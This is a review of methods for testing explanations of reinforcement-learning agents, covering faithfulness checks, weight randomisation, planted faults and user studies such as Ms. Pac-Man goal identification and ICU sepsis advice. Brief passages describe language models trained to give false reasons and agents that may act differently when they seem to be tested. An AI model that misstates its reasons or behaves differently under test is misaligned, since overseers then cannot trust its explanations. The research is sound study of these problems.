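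In Flappy Bird, six of the seven methods failed a basic check. Zeroing the features they ranked highest left the action unchanged more often than zeroing the features they ranked lowest. The agent chooses to do nothing roughly ten times as often as it flaps, so zeroing features can easily leave its action unchanged.

If a method produces negative scores, its "most important" feature can be the one with the largest score or the one with the largest absolute value. Xiong and colleagues tried both and kept the better result. This favours those methods over ones with only positive scores, such as SARFA, which had one attempt. The benchmark also measures stability, which is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, but an explanation that always named the same feature would be perfectly stable even if it were unfaithful.

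Tests of faithfulness can disagree even when none of them is broken. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these measures are sufficiency, which is how much the output falls when only the features the explanation names are kept, and comprehensiveness, which is how much it falls when only those features are removed.

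Suppose a car faces a red light and a pedestrian on a wet road, and it brakes with probability 1. Either the light or the pedestrian is enough to make the probability of braking 0.8 on a dry road and 1 on a wet one. With neither present, the probability on a wet road is 0.1. One explanation of the braking names the light, and another names the wet road.

| Explanation | Fall if only this feature remains (lower is better) | Fall if this feature is removed (higher is better) |
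|---|---|---|
| Red light | 0.2 | 0 |
| Wet road | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The red light scores higher on the first measure, and the wet road scores higher on the second. Shanklin and colleagues argue that evaluators have to justify their choice of test by what the explanation claims and how people will use it. A passenger who asks what was enough to make the car brake needs the first measure, while an investigator who asks what would have prevented the braking needs something closer to the second.

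*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) tests written explanations by using them to predict what an agent will do. The researchers trained three agents to play the game Crafter with different rewards, including one that loses points for attacking monsters. For each of 41 questions about the agents, a language model reads an explanation and writes five predictions of what the agent would do after a specific change to the situation. The researchers then make each change and run the agent. The score is the share of correct predictions.

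The best existing system scored 0.20. The researchers' own system, FAX, splits a draft explanation into claims, tests the doubtful ones on the agent and deletes those that fail. If the draft says the agent made a pickaxe to get iron, FAX can remove the iron and check whether the agent still makes the pickaxe. FAX scored 0.46. Asking the language model to reconsider its draft without these tests gave only 0.18. All the explanations written by language models scored at least 0.95 for fluency, so readers could not have identified the better ones by their style.

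FAX has an advantage because it checks its claims much as the benchmark scores them. The predictions also come from each explanation, so an explanation with a few simple claims may get an easier test. Even so, over half of the predictions drawn from FAX's explanations were wrong.

Kim and colleagues also found that a language model can score highly by using general knowledge. On three standard datasets, including one for predicting diabetes, a language model without any explanation tools scored highest, at 0.74, because it could often guess what a sensible classifier would do. Similarly, someone who had never examined a self-driving car could correctly predict that it brakes for people at marked crossings.

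### Scrambling the network

An explanation of what an agent learned should change if the agent loses what it learned. In a randomisation test, researchers replace the network's trained weights with random ones and compare the explanations before and after. If a saliency map looks much the same, it probably reflects the image rather than what the agent learned.

Huber and colleagues ran this test on five methods, using 1,000 states from each of four Atari games. They randomised the output layer first, then one more layer at a time, and compared the maps using three similarity measures.

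| Method | How it hides parts of the frame | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity | Black squares | Passed |
| RISE | Many random masks | Passed |
| SARFA | Black patches, scored for the chosen action | Passed |
| LIME | Whole segments of the image | Passed on two measures, high similarity on the third |
| Noise Sensitivity | Blurred spots | Depended little on the output layer |

LIME's high similarity is probably harmless. LIME divides a given frame into the same segments every time, and the third measure responds to the edges of those segments.

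The result for Greydanus and colleagues' method, Noise Sensitivity, is more serious because the output layer has the most direct effect on the action. Blacking out spots instead of blurring them made hardly any difference. Scoring only the chosen action, instead of adding up the squared changes for all actions, made the maps depend much more on the output layer. Huber and colleagues think the original formula measures how much a blurred spot disturbs the outputs overall, regardless of which action they favour.

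The test is easy to run and would also catch many written rationalisations. The remarks of the 2018 Frogger system, for example, could not have changed as long as the agent made the same move. But passing shows only that an explanation depends on the network. The Shapley values that gave a pedestrian half the credit for the car's braking are misleading, yet they would pass because they would change if the engineers scrambled the network's weights.

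### Planting a known answer

Nobody knows the true reason for most of an agent's decisions, so researchers sometimes test explanations on an agent built to have a known reason. Greydanus and colleagues did this with hint pixels, and the ASQ-IT study used a car that tried to crash under certain conditions. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) used the Space Invaders agent that could not see its own laser cannon. Seeing the generated images raised the share of non-experts who identified this flaw from 57% to 90%, according to *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026).

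A cannon that never moves in the images is good evidence only if the images look different for an agent that can see the cannon. Huber and colleagues repeated the test for GANterfactual-RL and found that both methods sometimes altered the cannon for such an agent.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted answers on a much larger scale in *Pando*, though in language models rather than agents trained by reinforcement learning. They trained 720 models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules based on one to four of ten listed facts. Some models learned to give the true rule as their reason, some gave no reason, and some gave a false reason based on other facts. An evaluator, also a language model, saw ten decisions and had to predict 90 more.

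| What the evaluator saw | True reasons | No reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Ten decisions and the text the model gave when asked for a reason | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Ten decisions and the best gradient-based attribution | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |

Stated reasons helped most when they were true and hurt slightly when they were false. Attributions helped by about 4 to 6 percentage points regardless of the model's stated reasons. Most other tools for reading the network, including sparse autoencoders, did not help reliably. When the rule used four facts and the model's output included no reasons, every method scored about 60% or less.

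### Faults that nobody planted

A tool that finds planted faults may miss faults that arise on their own. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used different training methods to plant the same three habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in language models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, but how well tools could detect the habit still depended strongly on the training method. The habits were often harder to find when the researchers mixed them into the model's ordinary training, which is closer to how an unplanned habit would arise.

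Planting can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) show in *How to train your model organism* that this kind of training can damage a model's other abilities. They retrained 80 of the *Pando* models with a gentler method. One tool, which translates activations into likely words, improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. A tool's poor result may therefore be due to damage to the model.

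Both studies concern language models, but engineers would face a similar problem with a self-driving car. If they planted a fault by deleting every pedestrian from its input, the car would miss people in all conditions, whereas a natural fault may appear only at dusk or on streets without stripes.

Rachum and colleagues propose to score explanations by whether they help someone repair a faulty agent. A language model that writes code would receive a broken agent and one explanation method, and its score would be

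(P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_clean − P_broken)

where P is performance and "clean" refers to an agent that never had the fault. If the broken agent earns 20 points, the clean one 100 and the repaired one 80, the score is 0.75. If the same programmer reaches 70 points without an explanation, for a score of 0.625, the explanation gets credit for only 0.125.

The benchmark has no results yet. Its planned faults include an agent with a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99 and a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high. Rachum and colleagues expect at least one explanation method to make a repair worse by pointing to a real symptom that isn't the cause. They acknowledge that success with planted faults is evidence about those faults, not about faults in deployed systems.

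Repairing a fault can also confirm an explanation when nobody planted the fault. Xiong and colleagues describe bots in a fighting game that attacked twice before using a special skill, although expert players use it after one attack. TabularSHAP pointed to an input that marked the skill as unavailable. The developers found a bug that made the software treat a bot as off the ground after its first attack. After they fixed it, the bots learned the expert move. This is only one success, and the method's inventors chose it.

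### Different processes, the same behaviour

More tests rule out more explanations, but they rarely leave just one. Suppose ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the road has stripes, describe every situation a car can meet. That makes 1,024 situations, and engineers test 1,000 of them. If the car can only brake or not brake, 2²⁴ policies, nearly 17 million, fit all the results and differ only in the other 24 situations. Most of these policies would be bizarre, but engineers would have to use judgement to rule them out. They might wrongly reject the policy the car actually learned, because one that ignores people and responds to paint could also seem bizarre.

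Testing the last 24 situations would show what the car does but not how it decides. One car might predict a collision and brake to avoid it, while another has learned to brake at less than 9 m. Both could act identically in all 1,024 situations, but the explanation "it braked because it predicted a collision" would be true only of the first. The difference would matter if engineers fitted stronger brakes and updated the first car's predictions, because the first car might then brake later while the second would still brake at 9 m.

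Changing activations inside the network can separate some of these possibilities. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) argues that when robots write out their reasoning, each step must be consistent with earlier ones for the text to be faithful, but consistency doesn't prove that one step led to the next. Showing that it did requires an intervention. People can also manipulate explanations, for example by presenting one that fits the tests but hides what the system relies on.

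### When prediction is enough

One can reasonably argue that people mainly need to predict an agent's next dangerous action, because harm comes from what the agent does. A safety driver who knows that the car will not brake can take over without knowing why. If two networks act alike in every situation they will ever be in, choosing the wrong explanation of how they decide won't injure anyone.

This reply works when the test situations resemble those in use, include enough dangerous ones, and involve the same version of the agent that is in use. Testing enough dangerous situations is hard. If a surrogate predicts the car's action correctly in 100 independent dangerous situations, its error rate in such situations could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent dangerous situations without an error.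 Successive frames from one drive aren't independent.

Predictions of the agent's behavior become unreliable in a new city, after retraining, or if the agent behaves differently when its inputs suggest it is being tested. In these cases, knowing what the agent responds to helps people choose which new situations to test.

Prediction is also of little use after an accident. If a car hits a pedestrian on a street without a marked crosswalk, investigators already know what the car did. They need to find out whether it had learned to rely on crosswalk stripes or had a dirty camera, because the first fault could affect every car with the same network and the second might affect only this one.

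## Whether explanations help people judge an agent

An explanation can be faithful and still fail its user because it takes too long to read or answers a question they didn't ask. A complete list of a network's weights, with instructions for multiplying them, is a perfectly faithful explanation of why a car braked, but no safety driver could use it. SARFA's saliency maps change when the network is scrambled, so they depend on what the agent learned. Yet when people used such maps to work out an agent's goal, they did no better than guessing.

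To find out whether an explanation helps people, researchers have to test it on people. Only 55 of the 238 papers in Saulières's survey did so, and the same number compared their explanations with those of another method.

Many user studies ask whether participants found an explanation satisfying or trusted the agent more. These ratings can't establish whether the explanation helped people judge the agent. More trust is an improvement only if the agent is trustworthy, and in Singh and colleagues' study of world models, the generated images increased trust in an agent that failed every time. Satisfaction can also be misleading. In one of the COViz studies, most participants gave the lowest ranking to the combination of explanations with which they answered the most questions correctly.

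Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, add that ratings can depend on how researchers word the questions and on who answers them. They would still collect ratings, partly because ratings may indicate whether people will adopt an explanation. But they would compare the ratings with what people can do with the explanation.

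### Guessing an agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, made that comparison. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different goal:

- **Eat dots:** 1 point for every dot.
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** 1 point for every pill, and 1 for every ghost eaten during the short time that a pill makes ghosts edible.
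- **Survive:** half a point for every time step alive.
- **Lose a life:** minus half a point for every time step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

The researchers recruited 100 people online. For each question, participants saw a situation from the game with an explanation of one agent's decision, and picked which of the four goals the agent had. They answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation: a video of what the agent did in a similar situation during training, a forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps, a sentence describing its next action, and a SARFA map.

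| Explanation | Correct goals | Confident or very confident answers | Average rating of own understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training video | 53.0% | 68% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 45% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 3.50 |
| SARFA map | 22.5% | 47% | 3.23 |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants did clearly better than that for all four goals only when they saw the videos, and even then just 11 got all four questions right. The videos show what the agent did next from a similar position, without describing how it decides. Seeing this seems more useful for recognising a goal than knowing which pixels affected one move.

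Participants felt they understood the next-action sentences almost as well as the videos, although they were right little more than half as often with the sentences. They rated the reward forecasts lowest for understanding, but their accuracy with them was second highest. Towers and colleagues found no correlation between how well participants felt they understood the explanations and how accurate they were.

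Participants were also overconfident. Of the 188 answers they gave confidently or very confidently after seeing a SARFA map, only 24% were correct. Confidence was more informative with the videos, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. An operator's confidence needs to track accuracy because the operator has to know when to ask for a second opinion.

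### Why saliency maps suggested the wrong goals

For each of the four agents, the most common answer after a SARFA map was wrong. For example, people mistook the agent that ate dots for one that pursued pills and ghosts, and the agent rewarded for dying for one that ate dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that a map works only if people and the network agree on which features matter for a given goal. A map that marks a nearby ghost fits an agent that is chasing the ghost, fleeing from it or about to run into it on purpose. Viewers have to infer the goal from their own idea of how to play, and because many people have similar ideas, they make similar mistakes.

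The overall pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because random guessing would put a wrong goal first for all four agents about a third of the time. The result for the agent rewarded for dying is harder to attribute to chance, since 37 of 100 answers were "eat dots" and the next most common answer got 25.

The study included that agent to test whether people can recognise behaviour that makes no sense to them. With videos, 45 of 100 answers about it were correct, but in 28 people said it was pursuing pills and ghosts, and in 21 they said it was trying to survive. People can evidently mistake an agent that seeks out danger for an ordinary player who is bad at the game.

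People may also prefer to believe that an agent is acting sensibly. With the next-action sentences, participants chose "survive" 144 times and "lose a life" 86 times, although each was correct 100 times. Towers and colleagues suggest such a bias but call for more research. The evidence is mixed, because participants chose the equally sensible "eat energy pills and ghosts" only 59 times.

The reward forecasts worked best for the agent rewarded for dying, with 50.5% correct answers, compared with close to chance for the other three. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so people only had to notice the minus sign. This clue depends on how the designers wrote the reward function. If they had given the agent a point for every life it lost, its forecasts would have been positive like the others. Forecasts for a driving agent whose designers forgot the collision penalty would also lack a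 minus sign to reveal the mistake.

### Saliency maps, reward bars or both

Reward bars show what each part of the expected reward is for, whereas a forecast of the total does not. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) tested how reward bars and saliency maps affect people's mental models, their ideas of how an agent works. They recruited 124 students who had never taken an AI course.

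The agent controlled a tank in a simple strategy game and had to attack one of the objects around it at each of 14 decision points. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points if it or its allies were damaged. The students predicted the agent's choice, then saw what it did, with saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions against four basic facts, such as that the agent tries to maximise its score.

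Students who saw both reward bars and maps gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither, but students who saw only one of the two did not. When the researchers pooled everyone who had seen the bars, with or without maps, the benefit of the bars was significant. The benefit of the maps, pooled in the same way, was not quite significant (p = 0.086).

The agent's values were also flawed because they still included penalties for attacking allies at random, which the agent had sometimes done during training but no longer did. Only eight students showed that they had noticed this flaw, and all eight had seen reward bars. This suggests that the bars can expose a fault in an agent's values, but about seven in eight of the students who saw them gave no sign of noticing it.

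The explanations helped less with the students' predictions. No group improved over the 14 decisions, even though the students who got explanations saw a new one after every prediction. At three decision points, students with both explanations predicted worst and those with none predicted best. At one of these points, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health. A student without explanations predicted this correctly and gave the same reason, while some students with both explanations tried to weigh everything they had seen.

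All four groups predicted the agent's choice no better than chance at two decision points where it attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies. At another, 77% of students predicted wrongly, many because they expected the agent to attack an enemy tank that was threatening an ally. The agent ignored tanks unless there was no other enemy, and students who had seen reward bars were more likely to predict this. Surprising choices like these are a good test of an explanation, because people can often predict obvious choices without one.

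Students who saw the bars also found the task significantly more mentally demanding than those who saw only maps. Students given both explanations needed more extra time than either the bars or the maps alone had required. In an earlier paper on the same experiment, Anderson and colleagues report that this group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. The limit was 12 minutes for the first decision and eight for each of the others.

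### Adding saliency maps to a summary

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested whether saliency maps help people when shown on well-chosen clips. They trained three Pac-Man agents: one with the game's normal reward, one rewarded only for eating power pills, and one with an extra 100-point penalty for being caught by a ghost. They then showed 133 online workers clips either selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV or sampled at random, with or without maps.

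Participants selected up to three objects that they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for correct choices and losing points for wrong ones. They also compared the agents in pairs and chose which one should play on their behalf, with a 10-cent bonus for each correct answer. Having people choose an agent is a better measure of trust than asking how much they trust it, because the choice has a right answer.

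| Clips | Saliency maps | Average score for choosing objects | Better agent chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

The choice of clips made more difference than the maps. Without maps, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV significantly improved both results, and with maps it significantly improved the choice of objects. Adding maps did not significantly improve any result, and people who saw them on random clips scored lower for choosing objects. The maps may have helped people describe a strategy in writing. Among those who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, written descriptions scored 2.13 on average with maps and 1.50 without (p = 0.088), mainly because people with maps noticed that the agents responded to what was close to Pac-Man.

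Most participants who had maps did not mention them when they justified their answers. *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, a shorter account of the study by Huber, Weitz and colleagues, suggests that maps are hard to follow in a moving video and that non-experts don't know what to conclude from them. One participant was unsure whether to prefer an agent that "looked" around the board or one that concentrated on a small area. Participants with training or research experience in AI chose the better agent more often when they had maps, but there were only 17 such participants.

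Because of these results, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* tested reward bars instead of the maps. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) had also reported that Iyer and colleagues' object-masking maps helped people predict a Pac-Man agent's moves no better than plain screenshots did.

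### Measuring what people can do

Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to measure actionability, which they define as an explanation's ability to change how people behave. They propose separate measures for people who look for faults in an agent and people who work alongside one.

| Purpose | What researchers measure | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | Whether people can predict the agent's next action | Says little about long-term behaviour and may be easy to guess |
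| Finding faults | Whether they can pick its goal from a list | Requires training several agents |
| Finding faults | Whether they can predict its next sub-goal | No agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Finding faults | Whether they know what would make it act differently | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computation |
| Working together | How well people and agents complete a task | People may succeed without the explanation |
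| Working together | How often they get in each other's way | Hard to measure |

For both purposes, researchers can also record how long people take. A measure has to suit the explanation it tests. If the explanation states the agent's next action, asking people to predict that action only tests whether they have read the explanation.

Gyevnar and Towers also recommend including a group that gets no explanation. Without such a group, Anderson and colleagues could not have discovered that their explanations sometimes made predictions worse.

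An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another. SARFA's maps helped chess players solve puzzles, and Gyevnar and Towers give this as an example of people completing a task with an agent's help. But the maps did not help Towers and colleagues' participants identify the goals of the Ms. Pac-Man agents. Chess players can check a suggested move by thinking it through, whereas these participants had no way to check their guesses.

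### Stopping a dangerous action in time

An operator has to stop dangerous actions and let safe ones through, and none of these measures directly counts how often they do. Overreliance means accepting an agent's action when it is wrong. An operator who overrelies on an agent can still get a good average score, because most of the agent's actions are safe. For example, if 10 of 100 actions are dangerous, an operator who approves all 100 is right 90% of the time but stops none of the dangerous ones.

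| | Dangerous actions stopped | Safe actions stopped by mistake | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 7 of 10 | 15 of 90 | 82 of 100 |
| With explanations | 4 of 10 | 3 of 90 | 91 of 100 |

In this example, the explanations make every action seem more reasonable, including the dangerous ones. The operator makes more correct decisions overall, so the explanations would look successful in a study that reported only the last column. But the number of dangerous actions that get through doubles from three to six.

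The experiments with Ms. Pac-Man, the tank game and Pac-Man did not measure overreliance, because participants could not stop an action. The xSRL study asked people to choose the safer of two agents, the ASQ-IT study asked them to find the trigger for a fault, and the SySLLM study asked them to match a summary to a video, so these studies did not measure overreliance either. But the overconfidence of participants in Towers and colleagues' study and the unearned trust in Singh and colleagues' study both suggest a risk of overreliance.

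An operator also has to act quickly. At 50 km/h, a car reaches a pedestrian 6 m ahead in about 0.4 seconds, which is too little time for a safety driver to read an explanation of why the car isn't braking. The explanation would have to help earlier, for example by teaching the driver before the trip that the car is unreliable on unmarked streets. Huang and colleagues' critical states serve this purpose. The students in the tank game had several minutes for each decision, and some still ran out of time.

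### Doctors and unsafe advice

Intensive care is a more realistic setting for studying overreliance, because a doctor can refuse a system's advice. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) assessed the safety of the AI Clinician, which uses reinforcement learning to recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For this assessment, they defined four clinical hazards in treating sepsis. Defining hazards in advance also helps experiments on overreliance, because researchers need examples of advice they know to be dangerous.

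*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes such an experiment. Physicians assessed six simulated patients with sepsis by reviewing their data and examining a mannequin. A researcher playing the nurse then asked them to prescribe fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for the next hour. Other doctors who tried the cases beforehand agreed 93% of the time with the researchers' ratings of what was safe and unsafe. Eye tracking can show whether a physician looks at an explanation, which a satisfaction rating can't. If physicians commit to a dose before they see any advice, researchers can also measure how much the advice changes it.

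*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* explains that it is difficult to decide what counts as unsafe, because there is no agreed correct treatment for every patient with sepsis and an unusual dose may be right for some. The researchers therefore designed unsafe advice that most clinicians would consider inappropriate, and an independent panel of intensive-care doctors checked it. This tests whether doctors reject advice that looks wrong, which is easier than rejecting advice that looks reasonable but would harm the patient.

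The paper also describes a "mysterious oracle dilemma". Developers hope reinforcement learning will improve on what doctors normally do, so even excellent advice will sometimes look wrong. A doctor who rejects all unusual advice loses the benefit of the system, while one who accepts it all because the system is better on average will sometimes harm a patient. An explanation therefore has to help the doctor tell good surprising advice from bad. In the tank game experiment, the students had the most trouble with the agent's surprising choices, which gives little reassurance that explanations can do this.

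Explanations may help doctors more before a system is used to treat patients. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* describes a system that used past patient records to learn readable recommendations for treating low blood pressure. Clinicians inspected the recommendations, and the researchers used their feedback to improve the policies. Reviewing a policy this way gives clinicians time to compare it with their own experience, because they don't have to make an immediate decision about a patient.

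### From games to a safety driver

It is hard to tell how well the results from games would apply to professionals. Participants in Towers and colleagues' study took a median of 14 minutes to complete a survey with four unfamiliar kinds of explanation, and some said the explanations or the task confused them. The survey had no attention checks during the questions, so some people may have just clicked through. Anderson and colleagues' students had two hours, but they saw only 14 decisions in a game the researchers had deliberately kept simple. Operators may spend years with the same system and might learn to use a saliency map that means nothing to a beginner.

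In other ways, the participants had an easier job than an operator. They knew that every question needed an answer, and they had time to think. A safety driver may watch thousands of correct decisions before the first dangerous one, and each correct decision gives the driver a reason to pay less attention to the next. The stakes were also low. In Huber and colleagues' study, choosing the wrong agent cost a participant 10 cents.

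Researchers could test an explanation under more realistic conditions with the car that responds to white stripes instead of people. They would put safety drivers in a simulator for many uneventful hours, give only half of them an explanation, and then send the car down an unmarked street with a pedestrian ahead. They could then compare how many drivers in each group braked in time. They would also need to count how often each group braked unnecessarily while the car was driving safely.
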